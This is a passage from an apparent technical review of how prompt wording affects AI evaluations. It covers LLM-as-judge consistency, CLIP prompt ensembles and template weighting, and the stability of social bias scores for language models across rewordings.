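The students gave Gemma-2's answers the same verdict under all twelve templates on only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. On the rest, its answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The share with a constant verdict was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 73% over all six benchmarks. The GPQA result is hard to reconcile with Hua and colleagues' view that these figures show templates barely affect correctness.

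This measure is strict, since one different verdict out of twelve is enough to break the agreement. It also rests on only 50 questions per benchmark, which gives the 52% a margin of error of about 14 points. A fairer summary uses Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, with the twelve templates as the raters. It converts directly into the share of the variance in correctness that comes from prompts, the measure that Romanou and colleagues used:

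$$\text{share due to prompts} = (1-\kappa)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of templates. The published kappas for the six benchmarks run from 0.67 to 0.79, which means that prompts account for between 19% and 30% of the variance, with GPQA Diamond at the top. Romanou and colleagues found about half for most open models, but they included typing errors and padding. Even with people marking the answers, the wording of the prompt had a considerable say in which questions a model got right.

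Romanou and colleagues also found large differences between benchmarks. On GPQA and MMLU, changes to the prompt accounted for more than half the variance, while on their other four multiple-choice tests question difficulty mattered more. On many GPQA questions, a small model probably doesn't strongly favor any option, so a slight change to the template can decide which one it picks.

### Judge models are sensitive to their own prompts

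A judge model is itself a zero-shot classifier, because it sorts replies into categories described in its prompt, such as "correct" and "incorrect". Hua and colleagues tried a second judge model on ARC-Challenge and got nearly the same results for most models. But for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 2.0 when Gemini judged its own replies. They did not vary the wording of the judge's instructions.

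In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models an original prompt and four paraphrases for each task, making 825 combinations of model, task and prompt. When they ran the same prompt five times, Fleiss' kappa between the runs was 0.89. Between paraphrases, it fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, though the values in its table of results by task and model average 0.40. Ten human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80.

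Kappa can be low even when most verdicts agree. If a judge approves 90% of replies under each of two prompts, the verdicts will match on 82% of replies by chance. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the question slightly. One prompt is about whether a reply is understandable and another about whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. The annotators responded to the same wordings much more consistently, which suggests that such differences were usually small.

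The wording of the judge's prompt could also change which model came first. In one test, the judges scored four models' answers to factual questions against a reference answer. Models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts, and one Qwen model placed anywhere from first to fourth. In a test of everyday dialogue, no model changed rank. The factual test is closer to how Hua and colleagues used a judge, but it used a five-point scale instead of a simple verdict.

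Wider scales appear to make judges less stable. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges with pairs of equivalent instructions and subtracted the disagreement that already occurred when a judge received the same prompt twice. The remaining loss of agreement, due to wording, was:

- 18.1 points for rating the coherence of a summary from one to five
- 5.7 points for deciding whether a statement is true
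- 4.5 points for choosing the better of two responses
- 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages

Merging the five coherence ratings into "high" and "low" cut the loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points. The loss also differed between judges, and on the true-or-false task Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6 points while Llama 3 8B lost 11.4. These judges had no reference answer, so a judge that only has to check whether a reply names option B should do even better.

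*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of how well models use software tools, gives reason not to generalize about the effect of prompt format. For one pairing of judge and judged model, changing the format of the judge's prompt moved its alignment score by more than five points, while changing the randomness of its output moved the score by at most 0.6. For a second pairing, the effect of format differed in size and, on hard queries, in direction.

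None of this cancels the improvement Hua and colleagues found. They used essentially one judging prompt for each benchmark, so the judge's sensitivity could not add much variation between the templates they compared. But a different judging prompt might have raised or lowered all the scores, or reversed a close ranking.

### Why image classifiers need a different explanation

CLIP doesn't write replies, and its scoring rule always picks one of the permitted labels. Crude scoring therefore explains none of the 4.6-point range across SigLIP 2's seven templates, or of the much larger swings on satellite images.

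Vague prompts explain a little more of the variation. Evaluators always give CLIP the full label set, but some class names, such as "boxer", are ambiguous without a suitable template. Ambiguity doesn't explain why synonyms for "photo" change accuracy on satellite images, because they don't make the class names any clearer or less clear. That variation comes from where the text encoder places the sentences in its embedding space, so reading the output differently won't remove it.

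Generative vision-language models write answers, so the scoring explanation applies to them. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that common test procedures lowered scores by discarding answers not on the class list. When models could answer freely, they fell behind only because the scoring program matched their answers to the classes badly. Other procedures raised scores by offering wrong options that were too easy to rule out. Kisel and colleagues attribute much of these models' reported weakness at classification to such flaws and to mislabelled images.

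Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, measured the effect of the scoring rule on questions such as "Is there a couch in the image?" Using the same prompt, they first compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and then also counted other spellings, such as "Yes". In two further versions, they added lettered options to the prompt and compared the probabilities of the letters.

| Model | "yes" or "no" | All spellings | A is yes, B is no | A is no, B is yes |
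|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 71.8% | 75.0% | 51.6% | 44.6% |
| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 86.0% |

Counting more spellings, which changes only the scoring, moved accuracy by 1.4 to 4 points. Switching to letters lowered the two smaller models' accuracy by 16 to 20 points, but this changes both the prompt and the scoring rule. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy barely changed in either case.

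When Zeng and colleagues swapped the two options in an earlier run, SmolVLM-256M changed its answer on 401 of 500 questions, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its answer on only 7 of 487. SmolVLM-256M mostly chose the same letter whatever it stood for, so its accuracy with lettered options was close to guessing. But it was often right about whether the object was there when the program compared "yes" with "no".

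## What do prompt ensembles solve, and what do they leave open?

A prompt ensemble reduces the effect of any one template that happens to work poorly, and it usually raises accuracy. But somebody still has to choose the templates, and the ensemble's score doesn't show how well the model does with any one of them.

### Averaging 80 templates into one vector

Radford and colleagues put each ImageNet class name into 80 templates, such as "a photo of many {}." and "graffiti of a {}." The text encoder embeds all 80 sentences for each class, and the program averages the embeddings and scales the result back to length one. This leaves one vector per class, as with a single template.

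Averaging text embeddings over 80 templates adds work only before the first image is classified. With 1,000 classes, the text encoder embeds 80,000 sentences instead of 1,000, but it does this only once. Each image then needs one cosine similarity per class, regardless of the number of templates. Averaging probabilities instead would require keeping 80 separate classifiers and running all of them on every image.

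In the earlier example, the photograph of a cat is at 30 degrees. Template A puts "cat" at 10 degrees and "lynx" at 45, and template B puts them at 22 and 50. Averaging the two templates' directions puts "cat" at 16 degrees and "lynx" at 47.5. Their cosines with the photograph are 0.970 and 0.954, which gives "cat" a probability of about 84%. Averaging the two templates' probabilities for "cat", 7% and 99%, would give only 53%.

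Averaging probabilities and averaging embeddings can also give different answers. At CLIP's low temperature, even a small gap between cosines produces a probability near 100%, so averaging probabilities comes close to counting votes. Suppose the cosine for lynx is 0.02 higher than the cosine for cat with each of two templates, but 0.05 lower with a third. Averaging probabilities gives lynx, while averaging embeddings gives cat (apart from small effects of the rescaling), because the 0.05 gap is larger than the two 0.02 gaps combined.

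An ensemble can misclassify an input that one of its members would classify correctly. The ensemble's border between cat and lynx lies at 31.75 degrees, between template A's 27.5 and template B's 36. It therefore labels a cat at 33 degrees as a lynx, although template B alone would classify that cat correctly.

The gain from the 80 templates on ImageNet varies by model and can be smaller than 3.5 points. In *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023) measured gains of 1.9 points for one version of CLIP and 0.3 for LiT, a contrastive model from Google.

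### Weighting templates without labels

A plain average gives a template that doesn't suit the images as much weight as one that does. Allingham and colleagues collected 247 templates that the developers of CLIP and LiT had written for various datasets, and looked for a way to weight them without labelled images.

Their method assumes that a suitable template puts at least one class sentence close to each image. For each template, it takes each image's highest similarity to any class and averages these values over the images. Used alone, this score gave odd results, such as ranking "a example of a person practicing {}." among the top ten templates for ImageNet. The researchers suggest this happened because words for people are common in web captions and because people often appear in test images whose labels concern something else.

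They therefore subtract a baseline from each similarity before taking the maximum:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_k \big(\cos(x_n, t_k) - b_{t,k}\big)$$

Here *t<sub>k</sub>* is the sentence for class *k* under template *t*, and *x<sub>n</sub>* is one of *N* test images. The baseline *b* is the midpoint between the sentence's average similarity to 20,000 random web images and its average similarity to the test images. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which keeps the many poor templates from outweighing the few good ones. A second version also drops every template whose score doesn't stand out from the rest.

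| Prompts | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, 11 other datasets | LiT, ImageNet | LiT, 11 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare class name | 63.94 | 65.67 | 78.26 | 74.15 |
| "A photo of {}." | 66.37 | 68.13 | 78.22 | 75.45 |
| Handwritten list for each dataset | 68.31 | 70.67 | 78.55 | 77.73 |
| All 247, equal weights | 67.59 | 68.98 | 77.49 | 75.58 |
| All 247, weighted | 68.56 | 70.71 | 78.90 | 77.94 |
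| Best of the 247, weighted | 68.60 | 71.15 | 79.26 | 78.71 |

Weighting the templates recovers the accuracy lost by averaging them equally and brings the mixed pool up to the level of the handwritten lists. The method in the last row is not as independent of labels as it looks, because Allingham and colleagues chose the threshold for dropping templates by comparing accuracies. Weighting also didn't help on EuroSAT's satellite images, where CLIP did best with all 247 templates weighted equally.

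One set of weights for a whole dataset can't suit every image, since a dataset may contain both photographs and drawings. *AutoCLIP* (Metzen, Saranrittichai and Mummadi, 2023) sets the weights separately for each image. It first classifies the image with equal weights. For each template, it then averages the image's similarities to the class sentences, counting the likely classes most, and gives more weight to templates with a higher average. A fixed rule limits how uneven the weights can be. With only two templates, the one with the higher average always gets about 72% of the weight. In the cat example, that is template B, and the probability of cat rises from 84% to about 96%.

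AutoCLIP beat equal weighting in 840 of 990 combinations of model, dataset and template set, and its average gain across all 990 was 0.45 points. The gain grew from 0.06 points with four templates to 0.57 with 200. AutoCLIP is slower than equal weighting because it computes new class vectors for every image. On one large CLIP model, this took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 0.08 for equal weighting and 12.6 for encoding the image.

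A template can also suit some classes better than others. For example, "an aerial view of" fits an airport but not an apple. *CARPRT* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each class its own template weights. The program first classifies all the unlabelled images with each template. For each template, it then averages the similarity between each class sentence and the images assigned to that class. A softmax over the templates turns each class's averages into its weights.

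With the same 247 templates and a CLIP model, average accuracy over eleven datasets was 64.3% with equal weights, 65.1% with shared weights, 65.3% with templates that people had picked for each dataset, and 67.5% with separate weights for each class. The comparison between class weights and shared weights is slightly unfair because Dong and colleagues left out the correction that uses random web images. But in Allingham and colleagues' tests, all the corrections together added only about half a point, so leaving this one out probably doesn't explain the 2.3-point gap. Class weights only matched the hand-picked templates on pets and flowers. Most of their lead over those templates came from satellite images, textures, scenes and human actions.

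Computing weights from the whole test set changes what the score means, because the answer for one picture can depend on the others. Someone with a single photograph to classify would need weights from other data, which can work. When Dong and colleagues computed the weights on ImageNet and reused them on four variants of it, accuracy was on average 1.3 points higher than with equal weights.

### Descriptions from a language model, and a test with random words

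A template has to fit every class, so it can't include details specific to one class, such as a tree frog's large eyes. Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *What does a platypus look like?*, had GPT-3 write separate sentences for each class. For ImageNet, they asked five questions per class, such as "What does a platypus look like?", and collected ten answers to each. They then averaged the CLIP embeddings of the 50 sentences, as is done with templates. This method, CuPL, raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 76.7% and average accuracy over 15 datasets from 73.4% to 74.8%. Accuracy rose on every dataset, by 6.5 points on textures but only 0.1 on cars.

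The natural explanation is that CLIP uses the facts in the descriptions. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Waffling around for Performance*, using a related method in which GPT-3 writes short descriptors, such as "a round shape" for a waffle. Some descriptors were plainly wrong, such as "webbed feet" for Peking duck, the dish. The researchers replaced GPT-3's descriptors with random words ("foot loud") and random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"). The table shows average accuracy over eight datasets. "Category" means that the prompt also names the general kind of thing, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle."

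| Prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default template | 57.34 |
| GPT-3 descriptors | 58.56 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |
| GPT-3 descriptors swapped between classes | 55.03 |
| Category, no ensemble | 58.96 |
| Category and random text | 59.47 |
| Category, random text and GPT-3 descriptors | 60.21 |

Random text did as well as the descriptors, so the gain from the descriptors alone isn't evidence that their meaning affected CLIP's accuracy. But meaning did have some effect, since descriptors from the wrong class lowered accuracy below the default template's, and adding the right ones to random text and a category still raised it by 0.7 points. A single prompt that named the category did better than either ensemble without it, though more than half of that gain came from EuroSAT, where the category was "land use".

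When Roth and colleagues added random noise directly to the class embeddings, accuracy stayed the same or fell, so noise alone does not explain why the random text helped. They conclude that averaging over varied sentences gives a steadier estimate of what the class name means.

The result may not extend to CuPL, whose sentences work better than the descriptors in this test. On ImageNet, Pratt and colleagues report 75.0% accuracy with such descriptors and 75.5% with handwritten templates. Researchers would have to run the same test on CuPL's sentences to find out whether its extra 1.2 points come from the sentences' meaning.

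In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) separate the effect of a description's meaning from the effect of repeating the class name in different surroundings. They use the class name only once, and all other texts are descriptions without it, such as "crispy brown crust" for apple pie. Their program chose up to five descriptions that distinguished an image's most likely classes, which gave higher accuracy than GPT-3's own lists (62.6% against 62.0% on ImageNet, and 53.8% against 51.8% on birds). Well-chosen descriptions can therefore help through their meaning. But the program chose them using a few labelled images per class, so the classifier was no longer zero-shot.

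### Ensembles for language models

A language model processes the template and the input together, so class vectors can't be prepared in advance. Voronov and colleagues instead run the model once per template, average the label probabilities and choose the label with the highest average. They also tried a simple majority vote, but it did badly on tasks with many classes. An ensemble of five templates takes five times as much computation as a single prompt.

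The table shows accuracy on film reviews, with standard deviations in brackets. The prompts contained two solved examples, so these results are not zero-shot.

| Model | One template | Five templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 79% (17) | 85% (9) |
| Llama 2 70B | 83% (14) | 95% (1) |
| Falcon 7B | 77% (16) | 81% (0) |
| Falcon 40B | 79% (17) | 93% (1) |

The two large models improved by 12 to 14 points, and their accuracy varied much less. An ensemble's expected accuracy can exceed the average of its members because confident correct predictions from some templates can outweigh less confident wrong ones from others. The ensembles' standard deviations are rough because they come from only five runs. Llama 2 13B remained quite unstable.

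### What an ensemble's score measures

An ensemble is a new classifier, and it can be more accurate than any of its members. SigLIP 2 scored 85.0% on ImageNet with the average of seven templates. With each template alone, it scored 82.0% on average and 84.5% at best. The 85.0% figure is correct for a developer who will use this ensemble, but too high for a user who writes one template.

The ensemble score also doesn't show how much results vary between templates. SigLIP 2 scores 85.0% as an ensemble, but its single-template scores span 4.6 points, and it loses to OpenCLIP with four of the seven templates. Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B look almost perfectly stable as ensembles, but their single-template scores have a standard deviation of 14 to 17 points. To show this variation, evaluators also have to report the score for each template.

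With an ensemble, accuracy depends less on any single template but partly on which templates are in the list. In Allingham and colleagues' tests on the Pets dataset, CLIP scored 88.9% with the prompt written for pets and 80.9% with an equally weighted average of all 247 templates. The single template "A photo of {}." scored 87.7%, so averaging hundreds of templates can be much less accurate than using one generic template.

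### Lists tuned on labelled data

Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets while developing CLIP. These sets often contain thousands of labelled images, which someone with a truly new task would not have. According to Allingham and colleagues, CLIP's developers tuned the templates by hand on such data over a year. Using labelled examples to write the prompts weakens the claim that the result is zero-shot, even though the model itself was not given any.

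With 50,000 validation images, luck can't explain much of the 3.5-point gain on ImageNet. The larger concern is that the templates reflect knowledge of the dataset. Pratt and colleagues point to "a toy {}." and "a black and white photo of the {}.", which suit ImageNet, where such pictures appear, but not a collection of aircraft photographs. An ImageNet score with these templates is therefore weak evidence of the accuracy CLIP would reach on a new dataset without similar tuning.

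Automatic weighting only partly avoids this problem. Allingham et al. and Dong et al. compute weights without labels, but both use the pool of 247 templates, which people wrote for these or similar datasets. For a subject that none of the template writers had in mind, the pool might contain no suitable template.

A list developed with one model may also favour that model. OpenCLIP, software that runs many contrastive models, provides all 80 of CLIP's templates and a shorter list of seven in its *zero shot metadata* documentation. Allingham and colleagues expected CLIP's handwritten lists to suit LiT less well. Over 16 datasets, replacing them with the weighted pool changed average accuracy by between −0.26 and +0.15 points for five versions of CLIP, and by between +0.22 and +0.56 points for three versions of LiT. The pool includes templates written for LiT, which may account for some of the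 difference. A bias of a few tenths of a point could change the result of a close comparison, but not one in which a model leads by five points.

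## Do bias scores for language models survive rewording?

Rewording a bias test usually leaves the direction of a recent language model's bias unchanged, but it can change the measured size by a factor of two or three. It can also reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. Older tests, which often used only a few fill-in-the-blank sentences, were less stable. In some of them, changing the tense or grammatical voice even reversed the direction of the measured bias.

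A bias score measures how differently a model treats social groups. People use it to support claims that a model is biased in a particular direction, that the bias is large or small, or that one model is more biased than another. Suppose that zero means no bias, and that a model scores 0.2 under one prompt and 0.4 under another. The direction of the bias is the same under both prompts, but its size differs. Whether the model's rank relative to other models also changes depends on how much their scores change.

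### Fill-in-the-blank tests

Few test sets record the gender, religion or ethnicity of the people in each text, so researchers often generate their own. They start from a template such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]." and fill it with pairs that differ only in gender, for example "my son" and "my daughter". A sentiment classifier then gives each sentence a probability of being positive. If sentences about men score higher on average and the difference is statistically significant, the researchers conclude that the classifier is biased towards men for that template.

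Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested whether verdicts about bias depend on a template's wording. They took seven sentiment templates from an existing collection and wrote 40 variants, such as "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTIONAL STATE] due to the situation." For 13 of the 40, the verdict differed from that of the original template.

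Only one of those 13 variants reversed the direction of the bias. Nine turned a significant bias towards men into no significant difference, and three did the opposite. Of all 40 variants, 28 showed a bias towards men, 11 showed no significant difference, and one showed a bias towards women. The direction was therefore more stable than a reader might infer from the count of 13. A very small change in the scores can also be enough to make a significant result non-significant, or the reverse.

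The direction of the measured bias was less stable in a test of logical inference. The classifier has to decide whether a sentence such as "An accountant bought a car" implies "A woman bought a car", and the right answer is always that it is unclear. The original test built about two million sentence pairs from a single template. With that template, the model gave the right answer 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male ones. When Seshadri and colleagues put both sentences into the passive voice, it gave the right answer 17.5 points more often for female words. Using two million pairs makes the average for one template very precise, but it doesn't measure how the result would change with another template.

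In a test of toxicity detection, two measures of the same bias moved in opposite directions. Both add up how far each social group's error rate lies from the overall rate. Across 43 variants of five templates, the total for harmless comments flagged as toxic fell by 25%, while the total for missed toxic comments more than doubled.

These three tasks all used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, after further training on labelled examples. The results are therefore of historical interest, because the model is old and the classifiers were not zero-shot.

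The fourth task, in which the model fills in a hidden word, needed no such training. It measures whether a trait such as "brave" makes "he" more likely than "she". As in contextual calibration, the score corrects for the model's built-in preference, here by dividing each pronoun's probability by its value when the trait is hidden:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p(\text{he} \mid \text{trait visible})}{p(\text{he} \mid \text{trait hidden})} - \log\frac{p(\text{she} \mid \text{trait visible})}{p(\text{she} \mid \text{trait hidden})}$$

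Suppose "he" has a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.30 when the trait is hidden, and 0.64 and 0.28 when the trait is shown as "brave". The score is about 0.13, and any score above zero counts as a male association. The table shows the share of traits with a male association under three templates.

| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| "[PERSON] is [TRAIT]." | 21.7% | 21.1% |
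| "[PERSON] was [TRAIT]." | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "[PERSON] can be described as [TRAIT]." | 6.1% | 2.7% |

Changing "is" to "was" tripled the share of positive traits associated with men, and the model went from linking most traits with women to linking most with men. But the shares of positive and negative traits associated with men stay within five points of each other in every row. The template shifted both shares together, so the model never clearly linked one gender with better traits. Counting scores above zero may also exaggerate the shift, because a small change in one direction can move many traits across zero if their scores are close to it.

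Some researchers respond to this instability by choosing templates with as little meaning as possible, such as "This is the [WORD]," which they call semantically bleached. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested eight of these and a similar ninth on BERT, the model on which RoBERTa builds. They drew 20 random sets of ten professions and used cosine similarities between embeddings to score how strongly each set reflected gender stereotypes. If the templates were neutral, they should all have ranked the sets in about the same order.

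The correlations between templates were often very weak, and some were negative. Scores from "There is the [WORD]." and "The [WORD] is there." had a slight negative correlation, even though the two templates contain the same words. Part of the disagreement may come from the study's design, since random sets from the same list of professions may differ too little in bias for any test to rank them. Delobelle and colleagues got steadier results when they used the embedding of the inserted word instead of one for the whole sentence. They recommend testing for bias in the tasks people use models for.

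### The direction holds better in realistic tasks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a test of this kind. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave Claude 2.0 paragraph-long descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, issue a visa or make a job offer. The test had 70 decision questions, and "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. For each question, the researchers tried every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts.

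They used label-probability scoring. Let *p* be the probability of "yes" after rescaling "yes" and "no" to sum to one. The discrimination score compares a group with a baseline, a 60-year-old white man:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p_{\text{group}}}{1-p_{\text{group}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{baseline}}}{1-p_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A score of +1 means the chance of a "yes" rises from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people of colour over the baseline, and disfavoured people over 60.

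A language model then rewrote the questions in six styles: first person, a formal bulleted list, a list of pros and cons, emotional phrases such as "This choice is incredibly important," text full of typing errors, and text with coded hints of prejudice, such as a wish for a "clean-cut all-American type". The direction of the discrimination stayed the same in every style, but it was generally larger with emotional language and smaller with the formal list.

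This result is probably steadier than those of the fill-in-the-blank tests because it is an average across 70 long, varied scenarios, so the peculiarities of one sentence have little influence. But it is less secure when a name such as "Jalen Washington" replaces an explicit statement of race and gender. With names, the effects shrank, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that other changes to their prompts could alter the conclusions.

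Newer models show a similar pattern. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is a widely used set of questions about short texts that mention two people. In half of them, the text does not contain the answer. For example, one text says that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the question is who the secretary was. The right answer is "unknown", and a model that names the woman has followed the stereotype. In *BanglaBBQ*, Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026) wrote an English and Bangla version about stereotypes in Bangladesh and ran it with three wordings of the instructions. A score of 0 means that the answers lean neither toward nor against the stereotype, and +1 means that every answer follows it.

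| Model | Language | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | English | +0.475 | +0.315 | +0.264 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Bangla | +0.402 | +0.141 | +0.311 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | +0.148 | +0.094 | +0.044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bangla | +0.219 | +0.140 | +0.106 |
| Qwen3-8B | English | +0.290 | +0.260 | failed run |
| Qwen3-8B | Bangla | +0.211 | +0.200 | +0.132 |

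All 17 scores are positive, so the direction of the measured bias was the same in every case. One of the two alternative wordings includes the instruction to answer "based only on the context above", which may encourage the model to choose "unknown" and so is more than a paraphrase. The instruction can't fully explain the lower scores, because the other alternative, which lacks it, also lowered GPT-4.1-mini's English score by at least a third.

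A study of geographic bias most strongly challenges the idea that rewording leaves the direction of a bias unchanged. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text. Given only the names or coordinates of places around the world, the models rated the residents' average intelligence from 0.0 to 9.9. An unbiased model would give every place the same rating or rate them at random. The researchers therefore correlated the ratings with infant mortality, which is higher in poorer places. A negative correlation means the model tended to give poorer places lower ratings.

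They repeated the test on 500 places with four changes to the prompt, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and a model called Jev-1.14. Jev-1.14 never refused to answer.

| Prompt | Luna, coordinates | Luna refused | Luna, place name | Luna refused | Jev, coordinates | Jev, place name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.48 | 10% | −0.62 | 12% | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| Reworded introduction | −0.41 | 4% | −0.42 | 21% | −0.75 | −0.89 |
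| Paraphrased topic | −0.58 | 0% | −0.60 | 8% | −0.73 | −0.83 |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.21 | 17% | −0.31 | 17% | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Reversed scale | −0.49 | 61% | −0.01 | 36% | −0.76 | −0.87 |

Jev-1.14's bias barely changed. GPT-6 Luna's bias kept its direction in nine of ten cases and vanished in the tenth, where the prompt gave a place name and 0.0 stood for the highest intelligence. Wongso and colleagues describe all four changes as preserving the meaning, but reversing the scale also makes the task harder. On a factual control question about infant mortality, Jev-1.14 failed to reverse its ratings to match the scale. GPT-6 Luna succeeded, so confusion about the scale does not obviously explain its missing bias. The two true paraphrases, in the second and third rows, never came close to removing either model's bias.

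### Why the size changes so easily

A bias score often combines how a model answers with how often it answers, and the prompt can change the second without the first. The BBQ score for unclear questions is a simple case:

$$s = (1 - a)(2b - 1)$$

Here *a* is the share of questions that the model correctly answers with "unknown", and *b* is the share of its other answers that follow the stereotype. With the first wording in English, GPT-4.1-mini named one of the two people in about 63% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 21%. Combining these figures with the published scores gives a *b* of about 88% for GPT-4.1-mini and 86% for Gemini, so the two models followed the stereotype about equally often when they named someone. GPT-4.1-mini's score is three times as high almost entirely because it answered "unknown" less often.

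A new wording that made GPT-4.1-mini more cautious would therefore lower its score even if its guesses stayed just as stereotyped. If it named a person in 35% of cases instead of 63%, its score would drop from 0.475 to about 0.26, roughly its score under the third wording. The sign of the score is much harder to change than the size, because it depends only on whether *b* is above or below 50%, and *b* is now 88%.

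Refusals have a similar effect in the geographic study. Its main bias score is

$$B = \rho \times \text{MAD} \times \alpha^2$$

where *ρ* is the correlation with infant mortality, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and *α* is the share of questions that the model answers. For GPT-6 Luna with coordinates, the original prompt gives −0.48 × 0.10 × 0.90², or about −0.039. The reversed scale gives −0.49 × 0.14 × 0.39², or about −0.010. By this score, the reversed scale removed almost three quarters of the bias, yet the ratings that the model did give were just as closely linked to poverty as before.

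The correlation is more useful than the score for judging whether the remaining answers are fair. The score rewards refusals, which may suit someone who regards every refusal to rate people's intelligence as a good outcome. GPT-6 Luna also rated almost every place close to 5.0, which keeps its score near zero under any wording. A model can therefore score near zero even if it consistently rates richer places higher.

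Bias scores also depend on which part of the response is scored. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) had eight models choose an answer and explain it, in four task formats. Three judge models then decided whether each explanation endorsed the stereotype. Of 7,959 responses, 61% were biased according to the chosen answer but only 33% according to the explanation. In most of the conflicting cases, the model chose the stereotyped option but did not endorse the stereotype in its explanation. Some of the formats force a choice between two statements, so a choice need not express agreement. The judges were not fully reliable, and their verdicts on the explanations matched those of human annotators 76% of the time on a sample of deliberately difficult cases.

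### Answers that change without any rewording

As Ku did with the LSAT, Gan and colleagues tested both changed prompts and repeated runs of the same prompt. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether they agreed with each of 200 statements of stereotypes, and phrased the question in five equivalent ways. The statements covered ten categories, such as age, religion and disability, with 20 in each. The models ran at temperature zero, which should make their output nearly repeatable.

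The answer changed at least once across the five wordings in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. To find out how much of this was random, the researchers took 40 of the statements and asked each model the identical question three times. The answer changed in 6.3% of cases. Five wordings give an answer more chances to change than three repeats do, so the fair comparison is with three wordings, where the answer changed in 10.5% of cases. Repeating the same wording therefore produced about three fifths as much instability as using three different wordings.

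The remaining difference of 4.25 percentage points is the best estimate of the effect of the wording itself. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.97 to 7.47 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small.

The models' overall scores, meaning the share of statements they agreed with, still varied across the five wordings, with a range of 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 14 points for Llama 3 70B. Random changes in individual answers would mostly cancel out over 200 statements, so they can't easily explain a range of 14 points. Some wordings must have made Llama 3 more likely to agree in general.

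### Which model is more biased?

As with accuracy, the prompt matters most when the models have similar scores. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave 2,016 BBQ questions about gender to twelve open models, in nine formats that differed only in the instruction and in whether the options had capital or small letters. Without solved examples, the correlation between the models' scores under any two formats ranged from 0.82 to 0.98 for accuracy on questions that the text answers, but from −0.18 to 0.77 for the bias score on questions it does not answer. In the worst case, knowing which models were more biased under one format did not help predict which would be more biased under another.

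These models, such as Llama 2 and OPT, were small and mostly bad at the task. With solved examples in the prompt, most of them answered about a third of the questions correctly, as expected from guessing among three options. Nine of the twelve had average bias scores within about one point of zero, on a scale from −100 to 100. Scores this close together were unlikely to produce a stable ranking. The study is good evidence against ranking weak models by their bias, but it does not show that a clear difference between capable models would disappear when prompts are reworded.

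Hida and colleagues also tested instructions to avoid stereotypes. Some reduced the bias under one format and increased it under another. A developer who tests such an instruction with a single format may therefore misjudge whether it works.

The newer models in *BiAxisBias* kept their order much better. Compared with the ranking from all five wordings combined, four of the wordings each reversed at most one of the 28 pairs of models, and the fifth reversed four. GPT-OSS 20B agreed with the fewest stereotypes under every wording, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from third to sixth. Most of the changes were in the middle of the ranking, where the scores were close.

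Changing the task affected the order of the models more than changing the words. Gan and colleagues put the same 200 stereotypes into four formats, three of which imitated well-known bias benchmarks, including BBQ. Nine of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once. In five pairs, one model was more biased in one format and the other was more biased in another, with a statistically clear difference each time. A claim that one model is more biased than another may therefore be true only for a particular kind of question.

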